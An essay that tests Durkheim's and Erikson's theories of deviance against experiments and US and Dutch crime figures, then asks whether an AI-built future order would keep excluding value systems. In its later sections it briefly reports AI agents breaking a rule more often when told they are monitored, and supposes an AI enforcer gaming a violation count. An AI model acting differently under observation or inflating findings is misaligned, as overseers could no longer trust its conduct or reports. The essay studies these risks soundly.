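Erikson's boundary crisis is harder to study in a laboratory, and the best-known attempt is sociologist Pat Lauderdale's *Deviance and Moral Boundaries* (1976). Lauderdale placed an accomplice in small discussion groups to disagree with the other members. Some of the groups learned that their existence was in danger. Their members rejected the accomplice more strongly than members of the unthreatened groups did, although the accomplice played the same part in both.

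Lauderdale's experiment avoids the two worst problems with the evidence from Massachusetts. Lauderdale decided which groups faced a crisis, so nobody had to identify one afterwards. The dissenter's behaviour did not change, so the harsher reaction cannot have been a response to worse conduct. The experiment is good evidence that a threat alone can make people less tolerant.

Lauderdale's experiment is weaker evidence about boundaries, because a group of strangers has little identity to be unsure of and the threat was to the group's survival. *Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016) describes an older theory by Leon Festinger that would explain the result more simply. Festinger argued that dissenters bother a group partly because they obstruct its goals. A group about to be closed down has an urgent goal, so its members have less patience with anyone who holds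 them up. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the accomplice dissent about something unrelated to the group's survival. If members still rejected the dissenter more under threat, Erikson's explanation would be more plausible.

Lauderdale's design also fixed the number of dissenters at one per group, so it cannot show whether a crisis produces more of them. Levine and Marques report a study by Dupuis and colleagues that suggests it might. People who disagreed with their group were most likely to speak out when they identified strongly with it and thought its position endangered the group's future. A real crisis may therefore both increase dissent and reduce tolerance of it, which would make court records from such a period very hard to interpret.

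The boundary claim also requires that onlookers learn something from deviance. In an experiment by Pinto and colleagues, also described in Levine and Marques's review, people read about one member who broke a norm and another who kept it. When both were full members of the group, readers judged the deviant harshly and strongly endorsed the norm. When the one who kept the norm was only a marginal member, readers were kindest to the deviant and most sympathetic to his or her position. Whether a deviant strengthens a norm therefore depends on the standing of the member who keeps it.

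Groups may also punish people for being too good. O'Connor and Monin, in the same collection of studies, examined why people reject "moral rebels", who take a principled stand when others go along. The main reason was that people imagined the rebel reproaching them. This suggests that a community doesn't always turn on its worst member, and that an ordinary town might find one of Durkheim's saints harder to live with than a petty thief.

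### Groups that kept their deviants

Erikson had studied small groups before he turned to the Puritans. In *The Functions of Deviance in Groups* (1959), he and Robert Dentler argued that groups tend to induce and sustain deviant behaviour, that this behaviour helps keep an enduring group stable, and that members resist expelling deviant members. Their examples were Quaker work groups and squads of Army trainees.

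A lecture outline from the University of Missouri–St. Louis describes two cases of this kind. Among Quakers, an odd member gave the others someone to treat with tolerance and care, two central values of their religion. Among Army trainees, a bumbler relieved tension, got the others to help and brought the unit together.

These observations suggest that a group can benefit from a misfit without having to punish him. The Quakers affirmed what they stood for by looking after their misfits. Erikson later defined deviance by the sanctions it draws, so either these groups had no deviants or his definition is too narrow. Widening it would weaken the necessity claim, because a community could always have misfits without always punishing someone.

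The evidence is thin, though. To show that misfits benefited their groups, Dentler and Erikson needed to compare those groups with similar ones that had no misfit. A squad of recruits cannot discharge a comrade, so his staying proves little. The help the others gave him is better evidence, but they may have helped because a clumsy recruit gets the whole squad into trouble.

### From a judgement to a punishment

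The students on Levari's ethics board each decided alone, but most laws and many verdicts need the agreement of several people. When individuals become stricter, the effect on a group's decisions depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose that each member of a board of seven votes independently and has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a doubtful proposal, which rises to 45 per cent as bad proposals become rare. If a majority decides, the board's chance of rejecting the proposal rises from 13 to 39 per cent. If rejection has to be unanimous, it rises from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent, and hardly anybody would notice that the members had become stricter.

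The people who make and enforce rules also differ from students. If judges and legislators are mostly older, Devine's results suggest that their standards will change less. On the other hand, Levine and Marques report a study by Stamkou and colleagues in which people of higher rank had a stronger preference for those who follow norms. Communities also have to pay for police and jails, a cost the students did not face.

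The experiments give some support to Durkheim and Tarde's shared view that people become stricter in their opinions when serious crime is absent. But no experiment of this kind has followed a group for long enough to see whether the group also makes its laws stricter.

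## Falling crime since the 1990s

Serious crime in the United States has fallen by more than half since the early 1990s, which brings the country fairly close to the case Durkheim imagined. In 1993, when the fall had barely begun, two American writers published opposite accounts of how the country's standards were changing.

### Two essays from 1993

In *Defining Deviancy Down*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1993), a senator from New York, started from Erikson's remark that the number of deviants a community "can afford to recognize" is likely to stay stable. He argued that deviance had grown beyond that level since the 1960s, so Americans had stopped counting some of it as deviant. He called the supposedly stable amount "the Durkheim constant", although Durkheim never proposed one. He also wrote, wrongly, that Durkheim seemed never to have considered that there could be too much crime.

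Moynihan thought some of the redefinition was well meant, and gave the emptying of the mental hospitals as an example. New York's state institutions held 93,314 adults in 1955 and 11,363 in August 1992. The federal government had planned 2,000 community centres to care for such patients by 1980 but helped to build only about 482. He thought other redefinition was self-interested, arguing that interest groups gained money and prestige by treating the growth of single-parent families as normal. He saw the rest as a kind of denial, in which people got used to violence. The killing of seven Chicago gangsters on St Valentine's Day 1929 shocked the nation, but by 1992, according to a comparison he took from James Q. Wilson, Los Angeles had the equivalent every weekend.

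Two of Moynihan's examples work against his argument. He saw no reason to think that mental illness had increased when the hospitals began to empty, so no surplus of deviance explains why the number of recognised patients fell by almost nine-tenths. If the community had a quota of deviants to fill, the hospitals would have stayed full. He also took the end of Prohibition, which lay behind much of the gang murder of the 1920s, as evidence that Americans had refused to tolerate those killings. But ending Prohibition made the sale of alcohol legal again, which is a clear case of defining deviancy down.

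The columnist Charles Krauthammer replied in a speech that summer, according to the AHA Foundation, and published it as "Defining Deviancy Up". He accepted Moynihan's account but thought it was incomplete. He argued that Americans were learning to tolerate real crime while also finding deviance in ordinary life, and he cited expanding ideas of child abuse, date rape and offensive speech. He suspected that people who felt helpless against muggers and murderers found it satisfying to pursue these newly defined offenses instead.

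The constancy claim is consistent with both essays because it allows any mix of leniency and strictness that keeps the total number of people punished the same. Suppose a town punishes 228 people a year, 200 for theft and 28 for insults. If thefts double and the town ignores the extra ones, it still punishes 228. If it lets half the thieves go and punishes 128 people for insults, the total is again 228. The judge Robert Bork, in a passage reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Pat Moynihan in Slouching Towards Gomorrah, by Robert Bork*, concluded that a community of saints and a community of felons would recognise about the same amount of deviancy.

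An example of redefinition, in either direction, is not evidence that the amount of deviance stays constant. Only a total could be, and neither Moynihan nor Krauthammer gave one. It isn't clear what they would have counted, since their examples include patients, unmarried mothers, murderers and students whose speech was judged unacceptable. Moynihan made the claim harder to test in his last pages, where he wrote that the constant "adjusts upwards and downwards" and is not rigid, and mentioned that the country was building prisons "at a prodigious rate". He meant this as modesty, but it is hard to imagine a figure that would contradict a constant that can move in either direction.

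Krauthammer's examples also fit poorly with Durkheim's argument, which was that people grow stricter about small faults because grave ones have become rare. In 1993 the rate of violent crime was within 2 per cent of its all-time peak, so if Americans were becoming stricter about sex and speech, it was for some other reason.

### How far crime fell

Part of Moynihan's argument can be tested. If too much crime had pushed standards down, a large fall in crime should let them recover. If the constancy claim is right, the authorities should respond to such a fall by finding enough new offenders to replace the old ones. The starting figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Crimes and Crime Rates by Type of Offense* (2003) and the latest from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

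| Offences per 100,000 people | 1991 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 758.2 | 327.6 | −57% |
| Murder | 9.8 | 4.1 | −58% |
| Robbery | 272.7 | 49.4 | −82% |
| Aggravated assault | 433.4 | 238.0 | −45% |
| All property crime | 5,140.2 | 1,534.8 | −70% |
| Burglary | 1,252.1 | 193.6 | −85% |

The murder rate in 2025 equalled those of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. Preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 show murder down another 23 per cent.

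These are police figures, and part of the fall could come from changes in what the police record. Murder figures are the least open to that objection. A national survey that asks people directly whether they have been victims also shows a fall. It found about 80 violent victimisations per 1,000 people in 1993, and *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives 23.3 for 2024. Conduct therefore improved by measures that do not depend on the courts.

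Aggravated assault fell less than murder or robbery, which may be a small sign of tightening standards. Whether an assault counts as aggravated is partly a matter of judgement, and if the rate had fallen by the same proportion as the murder rate, it would now be about 181 instead of 238. But surgeons have also become better at saving people who have been shot or stabbed, which lowers the murder count without lowering the assault count.

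### Who replaced the missing offenders?

The clearest evidence is the fall in juvenile arrests. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) reconstructs national arrest figures from 1980 onwards, which the federal government stopped publishing in full after 2020. Police made about 2.6 million juvenile arrests in 1996 and about 500,000 in 2024, a fall of 81 per cent. In California, youth arrests fell from 203,558 in 2000 to 32,325 in 2024, according to the Office of Youth and Community Restoration's *Understanding California's Youth Arrest Trends* (2025).

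Juvenile arrests for minor offences fell between 1996 and 2024, which is not what we would expect if the police had turned to lesser faults as serious ones became scarce. The Council's figures for violent, property and drug crime never totalled more than about 1.1 million juvenile arrests, so at least 1.5 million of the arrests in 1996 were for other offences, such as simple assault, vandalism and disorder. In 2024 about 330,000 were. Arrests also shifted towards more serious crime. Violent crime made up at most 6 per cent of juvenile arrests in 1996, and The Sentencing Project's *Youth Justice By The Numbers* (2025) puts its share at 8.5 per cent in 2024.

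The number of young people in juvenile facilities also fell, from 105,055 in 1997 to 29,314 in 2023, the latest count (Hockenberry, 2025, *Trends and Characteristics of Youth in Residential Placement, 2023*). The Sentencing Project finds a drop of 74 per cent since 2000 with adult jails and prisons included, so the courts did not simply send young people to adult prisons instead. Those who remain are held for more serious acts than before. Among young people awaiting a hearing or a placement, the share held for offences against persons rose from 35 to 50 per cent between 2013 and 2023, while the share held for breaking the terms of their supervision fell from 24 to 13 per cent.

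The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Youth Incarceration in the United States* (2025) looks at the same population and stresses that 52 per cent were held for non-violent offences. The numbers in the two accounts are consistent. American courts still lock up many children for minor offences, but far fewer than when crime was high.

Juvenile confinement rose by 18 per cent between 2021 and 2023, which a defender of constancy might cite as evidence. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *What Juvenile Justice Data Reveal* treats this rise as an interruption after the pandemic, not a reversal, and later figures support this. Police forces that reported in both years arrested 5 per cent fewer juveniles for violent crime in 2025 than in 2024, and 12 per cent fewer for property crime.

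Children may behave much as they used to, and police officers may now send them home with a warning instead of arresting them. The Council itself thinks that changes in enforcement explain part of the trend. But that would not support the redefinition claim, because it would mean that police became less willing to arrest children while crime was falling, and Durkheim expected the opposite.

The record for adults is more favourable to Erikson, at least at first. Total arrests rose until 1997, six years after violent crime had peaked. Adult drug arrests rose until 2006, when they reached about 1.7 million, and the adult imprisonment rate rose until 2007. For about fifteen years, then, American police and courts behaved roughly as the inverted Parkinson's law predicts, finding other work as muggers and burglars became fewer. But drug arrests had been rising since 1980, even when crime was high,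 so the shortage of other offenders can hardly explain the whole increase.

Arrests for the replacement offences also fell. Adult drug arrests dropped by 54 per cent between 2006 and 2024, and arrests of all kinds fell from about 15 million in 1997 to 7.5 million. An essay in City Journal (2024) argues that Moynihan underestimated how far the redefinition of deviancy would spread, and notes that drug laws had broad support when he wrote. Moynihan's explanation was that people overlook some deviance when there is too much of it, but attitudes to drugs kept softening after violent crime had fallen by half.

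Dutch authorities did not find enough offenders to fill their prison cells. Police recorded about 1.4 million offences a year in the early 2000s and about 800,000 by the end of the 2010s. The number of prisoners fell by roughly half in the decade after 2005, to about 60 per 100,000 people. Fewer crimes cannot account for all of these declines, because judges also used community service and shorter sentences more often, and some fraud moved online, where the police record less of it.

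The Dutch government's use of its spare prison capacity matters more for Erikson's argument. It closed more than a dozen prisons and rented out two others to house foreign convicts, one in Tilburg to Belgium from 2010 and one at Norgerhaven to Norway from 2015. By the mid-2020s the Dutch prison service was short of staff and places and was postponing some sentences. So a lack of capacity can limit punishment, as Erikson thought, but the earlier spare capacity did not increase it.

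### Wider definitions

Some of the evidence on the other side is good, but a broader definition, a rise in reports and a rise in punishment are easy to mistake for one another.

The FBI's figures for rape show how a change of definition can raise a recorded crime rate. Until 2012 the bureau counted only "forcible" rape of women. In 2013 it began to collect figures under a definition that covers any penetration without consent, of men as well as women. The new wording alone raised the rate by more than a third in one year, from 26.9 to 36.5 per 100,000. By 2018 the rate had reached 44.2, and since the definition had not changed again, the later increase must come from more offences, more victims going to the police or fuller recording. Neither increase shows how many men went to prison, because the FBI's definition governs what police forces report to the bureau, while state law determines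 what courts may punish.

Hate crimes are a newer category. AP's *Violent crime in the US dropped 4.5% last year, FBI data shows* (2025) quotes a researcher who notes that the 2024 total was the second highest in more than thirty years of counting, although violent crime as a whole was falling. The high total may reflect a society growing more sensitive to bigotry, but the hate crime label adds few new people to the list of offenders, because most of the acts involved, such as assault and vandalism, were already crimes. The label depends on an officer noticing the motive, and it may bring a longer sentence.

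In 2024 the organisers of the National Crime Victimization Survey asked half of the sample the old questions and the other half redesigned ones, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report a rate of violence of 23.3 per 1,000 with the old questions and 28.7 with the new ones. The rate of robbery was the same in both versions, and the rate of aggravated assault was nearly the same. The new questions produced higher rates of simple assault (18.8, compared with 14.4) and of rape and sexual assault (3.2, compared with 2.0). Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report.

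The old and new survey questions gave different crime rates for the United States in the same year. The property crime rate was 97.6 per 1,000 households with the old questions and 138.0 with the new ones. Vandalism, which the old total left out, accounts for 10.4 of the difference. Apart from sampling error, the rest presumably comes from questions that better help people remember. Comparing the old figure for one year with the new figure for the next would therefore give the false impression that Americans had suddenly begun to mind lesser offences more. With the new questions used in both years, violence other than simple assault fell by 25 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

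If people's own threshold had dropped, they should also be calling the police about a larger share of what happens to them. Moynihan noted that Americans reported only 48 per cent of violent crimes in 1990, and took this as a sign that they had come to regard crime as normal. In 2024, when there was far less violence, they reported 47.9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the survey changed in 1992 and the rate varies from year to year. Still, the figures don't support the idea that high crime had numbed people or that low crime has made them more sensitive to it. For simple assault, where one would expect a lower threshold to show, the reporting rate was 40 per cent in both 2023 and 2024.

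The best case for Durkheim that I would put beside these is British.

Parliament created the antisocial behaviour order in 1998, a few years after crime in England and Wales had peaked. It let a court forbid someone to do things that were not crimes in themselves, such as entering a particular street, if that person had caused "harassment, alarm or distress". Anyone who broke the order could go to prison for up to five years. Parliament thus extended the law to lesser faults while more serious ones were declining, and some people went to jail as a result. But the courts issued only about 24,000 of these orders in some fifteen years, far too few to offset a fall in crime of millions of offences a year.

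Outside the criminal law, the evidence for tightening is stronger. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the name "concept creep" for a change he saw in how psychologists used terms such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. Each term had spread outwards to new kinds of case, as when researchers who had studied bullying in schools began to find it in offices. Each had also spread downwards to milder cases, as when a single unkind act came to count as bullying. Only the downward spread resembles what Durkheim described. In laboratory studies, people widened a category as its members became rare, which suggests one possible cause, but psychologists had begun stretching some of these terms in the 1970s and 1980s, when crime was high. A wider definition of bullying may also lead to a training course or a difficult meeting without anyone being punished.

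The redefinition claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Standards have tightened for some kinds of conduct, chiefly sexual coercion, bigotry and the treatment of children, and loosened for others, especially drug use. Durkheim's argument does not predict which standards will tighten and which will loosen. Tarde's guess that opinion would grow stricter while the courts grew milder fits the treatment of American juveniles better than Durkheim's argument does, but it does not fit the long rise in adult imprisonment. The constancy claim fails for juveniles, whose arrests fell by four-fifths with no sign that other kinds of deviance took their place. The decline does not refute the necessity claim, because there are still half a million juvenile arrests a year.

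### Does a marked fall in crime mean trouble?

Moynihan also quoted Durkheim's warning that a social disturbance lies behind any marked fall in crime, but he did not test it. The 2020 pandemic was as large a disturbance as any rich country has had in decades, and the results were mixed. Robbery, burglary and theft each fell by 8 to 10 per cent that year, and the victim survey found less violence in 2020 and 2021 than in any of the next three years. Durkheim would have expected this, though the likely reason is simply that people stayed at home. But homicides rose by nearly 30 per cent, which FOX 10 Phoenix's *US homicide rate falls to 75-year low as violent crime declines* describes as the largest one-year jump on record, and aggravated assault and car theft also rose.

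The rate of aggravated assault fell by 25 per cent between 1991 and 2000, when the economy was booming for most of the period. It also fell by 16 per cent between 2007 and 2011, after a recession began at the end of 2007. The later fall seems to fit Durkheim's own example of assaults falling in times of scarcity, but since the rate fell in both good times and bad, a fall is not much of a sign of either.

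In 2025 the US violent crime rate fell by 9.7 per cent, the largest one-year decrease since 1936, as the country was recovering from the disruption of the pandemic. This fall is the clearest evidence against Durkheim's prediction, which links falling crime to social disturbance. A defender of the prediction could find a disturbance in American politics that year, but also in almost any other year. Durkheim did not say how serious the disturbance had to be or how soon afterwards crime should fall.

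## Would an order built with advanced AI always exclude some values?

Police and courts deal with offenders a few at a time and can reverse their decisions. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a much larger decision that would be harder to undo. Suppose a coalition of governments or companies controls AI systems far more capable than people and uses them to divide distant galaxies among groups with different ideas of a good future. These groups might include religious communities, environmentalists who want untouched worlds, and hedonists who want as much pleasure as possible. The coalition also adopts an exclusion rule, which denies some value systems a share of the resources or a say in decisions. At first the rule excludes only people who want to torture others. Once they are excluded, would the coalition find the next-worst group intolerable, and then the next?

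An order built with advanced AI might last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything human minds can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Nobody seems to have put this question in Durkheim's or Erikson's terms before. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) cite both men in *Deviant Machines*, but they write about AI agents that break into computer systems. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) uses Durkheim's idea that groups have regularities of their own. *Sacred values of future AIs* uses his idea that sacred things bind a group together, and speculates that AI systems might come to revere their own harmlessness, sort one another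 into aligned and misaligned, and enforce rigid norms. None of the three discusses how to divide resources among rival values, so applying Durkheim and Erikson here rests on analogy.

### Trading instead of excluding

One way to avoid exclusion is to let rival groups trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals that people can make only because their moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about the world's poor. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. Opponents can also trade, as when two people who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

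Ord would let people with any view trade, however unpopular, as long as the deal is better by both parties' standards than what would happen without it. This does not protect third parties. A group that enjoys cruelty could buy a galaxy from people who don't care what happens there, and both would be pleased. Ord acknowledged that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it, though he thought this very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part. He also noted that someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop.

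In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree about what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. But they think that in the far future, trade could give many groups nearly everything they want. For example, if most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life and a minority want the greatest total happiness, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach.

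Such bargains work best between people who want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. This may partly explain why heretics and inquisitors find it so hard to compromise. Groups can also disagree deeply without either being cruel. The *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who hope for very different successors, perhaps AI ones. To the first group, a future run by AI might seem empty even if nothing in it was morally offensive.

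MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat a great many unless he gives her some of his resources. On many moral views, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats would destroy most of the value of the future. They therefore want to prevent threats even if that requires some sacrifice, though they are not sure that a legal system that could do this would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They give no list of views too abhorrent to include. A ban on threats restricts what people do, so someone with vile values could obey it and keep his share.

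The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different arrangement, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would do what people now alive would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that he would include everyone because leaving people out is unfair and gives them a reason to fight.

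In a note added to that page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of one way of combining people's wishes. In this method the parties negotiate, knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to live in Hell, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create Heaven, the lottery is worth

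0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to each of the other 99 per cent. They would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create Hell.

This is a good reason to stop such people from extorting everyone else, but it doesn't show that they must lose their share. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the lottery as a starting point, because the 1 per cent's leverage comes from the chance of absolute power. If each group started with its own galaxy and could not reach anyone else's, the 1 per cent could threaten only the beings they created there. Protecting those beings would require a rule about what people may do with a galaxy.

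Arbital describes one exclusion rule, in case most of humanity turns out to be willing to keep artificial people as slaves. The AI first works out what everyone would want. A model of the project's contributors can then veto the result but not amend it. If it does, the AI repeats the process, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the model vetoes the new result too, the AI shuts down.

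The rule's criterion is fixed and applies at most once, so the list cannot keep growing. The rule is also roughly fair, because people who would ignore everyone else can hardly complain of being ignored. But its verdict on each person depends on what a simulation of them would do with powers they have never had. Unless the simulation is very accurate, this is uncomfortably close to the Salem witch trials, where the court convicted people for what their spectres were said to have done.

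### Enforcement without a limit on capacity

Erikson derived his constant number of deviants from a community's limited capacity to find and punish them, and AI would weaken that limit. Once a system can monitor one settlement, its owner can copy it to monitor a million, which mainly takes more computing power. If a court always punishes as many people as it has room for, and it has room for the whole community, it will punish everyone. The number of people excluded could therefore grow.

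Spare capacity alone would not make enforcement grow. The Dutch did not fill their spare prison cells with new offenders, and the Soviet purge grew because officials had reasons to exceed their quotas. An AI system has no career to protect, but if its owners rewarded it for the number of violations it found, it might keep looking for more, much as Ezhov's regional chiefs did.

The risk of conflict also holds majorities back. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* observes that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing a 49 per cent minority without loss or risk. Suppose each member of the majority would gain 1 unit from suppressing the minority and lose 100 in a civil war. The majority will go ahead only if it thinks the chance of war is below 1 per cent. If an AI can guarantee victory without a fight, a gain of 0.01 is enough, so communities might exclude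 people they only mildly dislike.

Automated judges also make mistakes, and these matter more as real offenders become rarer. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) gave language models long passages with varying amounts of harmful text. The share of flagged sentences that were harmful closely followed the share of harmful sentences in the passage, so the models did little better than flagging at random. They did better when given one sentence at a time. The models tested are now well behind the best, but even a much more accurate judge would have a similar problem. If one person in 1,000 is a violator, a judge that catches every violator and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

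In a community of perfect saints, that judge would still flag 1 per cent at every review. If the errors are independent and exclusion is permanent, about 37 per cent of the saints will be left after 100 reviews (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The number excluded grows even though nobody's conduct or standards have changed. Even if Durkheim was wrong about how sensitive saints would be, a fallible judge that never readmits anyone would keep finding offenders among them.

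### Would identical minds need exclusions?

Copied AI minds would weaken Durkheim's premise that heredity and surroundings make every conscience different. MacAskill, quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, stresses that software can be copied with high fidelity. Copies would have the same "heredity" and could have very similar surroundings.

Copies of a present AI system can still behave differently. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,260 AI agents were instructed not to post about their own tasks in a shared chat. Among the agents that ran on the DeepSeek model, 27 per cent broke the rule when told that someone was monitoring the chat, compared with 21 per cent otherwise. Their circumstances differed slightly, since some had read a message from a peer that cheated and others had a silent peer. Such models also generate their words partly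 at random. Better training might bring the rate of rule-breaking close to zero, but small differences in what each copy has seen could still add up over thousands of years.

AI could also make people less alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine some people remaining human while others upload their minds and alter themselves in a million different ways, each advised by AIs with a different character. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same spot are still close after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If they are right, a community that excluded everyone it disagreed with would soon have new disagreements among those who remained.

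A coalition that filled the future with copies of one carefully chosen mind might never need to exclude anybody, and Durkheim's claim that every society has crime would be false there. But whoever chose the mind would already have excluded every other value system. The society's morality would probably also petrify, as Durkheim feared, because there would be no dissenter like Socrates to challenge it.

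### Other ways to mark a boundary

A community might be able to mark its limits without excluding anyone, as Erikson conceded. A settlement that covered everyone would have no outside rivals to fight unless it met aliens, so it would have to rely on rituals and history to mark those limits.

History is the more promising of the two. Children can learn why torture is wrong from accounts of the Soviet purge, even if there are no living torturers to condemn. Remembering real atrocities might also keep people's judgement steady, as extreme cases did in the laboratory. Reviewers who remember what the worst regimes did may be slower to treat a disagreeable neighbour as evil.

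Rituals can involve punishment without excluding anybody. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) simulated groups of agents that learn by trial and error, and found that rules against harmless acts can help them learn to enforce and obey rules in general. A community could therefore practise enforcement with rules about dress or table manners. But trivial rules are not always safe. Quakers were punished for keeping their hats on in court.

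Some exclusions would not mark a boundary. If developers removed an unwelcome value while training an AI, the public would see no trial and might never learn that the value had been possible. The secret part of the Soviet purge was similarly hidden from the public.

### Ten value systems

Whether the list of excluded value systems keeps growing depends mostly on the wording of the exclusion rule. Suppose the coalition scores ten value systems for abhorrence, giving each a different score from 1 to 10, and reviews them repeatedly without ever changing the scores.

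| Whom each review excludes | Systems excluded, review by review | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| Any system that scores above 8 | 9 and 10, then none | 8 |
| Any system more than three points above the current average | 9 and 10, then 8, then none | 7 |
| Any system more than 1.2 standard deviations above the current average | 9 and 10, then 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 one at a time, then none | 2 |
| The worst remaining system | 10, then 9, and so on down to 2 | 1 |

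The average starts at 5.5, so the three-point rule puts the cutoff at 8.5, which removes 9 and 10. The average then drops to 4.5 and the cutoff to 7.5, which removes 8. The remaining seven average 4, and the worst of them, 7, is exactly three points above that, so the process stops. If the rule also removed anyone exactly three points above the average, 7 would go too, but no others.

The rule based on standard deviations goes much further because its margin shrinks as the systems become more alike. When *n* systems remain, the worst is

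√(3(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))

standard deviations above the average. This comes to 1.57 for ten systems and is still 1.22 for three. Durkheim assumed something similar about his saints. A coalition might adopt such a rule by accident. "Exclude only extreme outliers" sounds moderate, but what counts as an outlier depends on who is left.

The last rule excludes a system just for being the worst. Some system will always be the worst, so the rule keeps excluding systems until only one is left. The fall in American juvenile arrests is no evidence that people follow this rule by habit.

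Exclusion can also change who decides. Suppose ten systems have one vote each, and excluding system 8 takes a two-thirds majority. Systems 1 to 6 vote in favour and 7 to 10 vote against, so the motion fails with 60 per cent. If 9 and 10 are then excluded and lose their votes, the same six supporters make up 75 per cent and the motion passes, even though no system has become less tolerant of 8.

Greed might also encourage exclusion. If the ten systems divide the resources equally, each has 10 per cent. Excluding two raises each remaining share to 12.5 per cent, and excluding a third raises it to 14.3 per cent. A group might sincerely find another abhorrent and still be more willing to say so when it would gain part of the other's share.

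### What a value system can lose

Excluding a value system could mean disapproving of it, denying it a vote on common rules, or forbidding anyone to use resources to pursue it. A coalition could disapprove of systems 6 to 10, deny a vote to 9 and 10, and still leave all ten with a share of resources.

As long as people's values differ, they will like some values least, so we can safely predict that there will always be disapproval. Tarde expected a community without serious crime to go no further than disapproval. The claim that every order must leave somebody with nothing needs much more evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some views are easy to satisfy, and they recommend giving these at least a small fraction of all resources, because this would take very little from the others. For example, a group that wants one quiet planet could have it with little loss to everyone else, even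 if they all find the group repellent.

Losing influence is serious because a group without a vote has no good way to defend its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority might ban things it does not value but a minority values highly. They also think good compromises are less likely if only a few people hold power.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives another reason to spread power. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or use to create something that everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of simulations of himself at 1 and a galaxy used for the common good at only 0.01. Anyone who switches alone loses, but if all million agree to switch, each gets 10,000. The essay tentatively concludes that power should be fairly widely distributed, so that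 there is more to gain from such agreements.

This argument gives unpopular groups only limited protection. If the others can confiscate a group's galaxy, they can use it for the common good without an agreement. Ord's trades also depend on what happens if nobody makes a deal. A group gains from bargaining only if its share is already secure, so a coalition would have to settle who owns what before trade could replace exclusion.

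### Mistakes that last

The Salem authorities reversed course within months, partly because some officials began to have doubts and partly because accusers began naming people with powerful friends.

A permanent settlement run by AI might have neither advantage. The excluded would have no votes and perhaps no friends with votes, and an automated enforcer might never refuse an order. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested AI systems that judge whether text is safe, and found that most kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples when given more context. Such a judge would not be swayed by a panic, but it might ignore good evidence that it was wrong.

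The harm done by a wrongful exclusion depends on how long it lasts. If people review the order every century and have a one-in-ten chance of noticing the mistake each time, it will last about 1,000 years on average. That is dreadful for its victims, but it is a thousandth of the time if the order lasts a million years. Without any review, the mistake would last the whole million years.

Arbital illustrates the danger by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They might have excluded pacifists as cowards and felt sure they were right. We would like to think our own list would be better, and the Greeks would have thought the same of theirs. This is a strong argument against making a long list of forbidden values permanent.

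### Safeguards and their costs

The case for excluding some values is also strong. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 1,084 people in six countries about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to make evil people suffer forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. The essay argues that fanatics may refuse moral trade because they tend to see compromise as betrayal and resist reflection. It also argues that advanced AI could let them carry out their wishes.

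Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and many of these people might be horrified to see a real hell. But even if only one in a hundred of them meant it, the suffering could be immense. Excluding everyone who gave these answers would shut out between a ninth and a quarter of the population in these countries. A ban on creating hells would prevent the same harm and leave people free to hold the belief, vote and keep their share. The essay says that many fanatics can reform and that we should not treat them as irredeemably evil.

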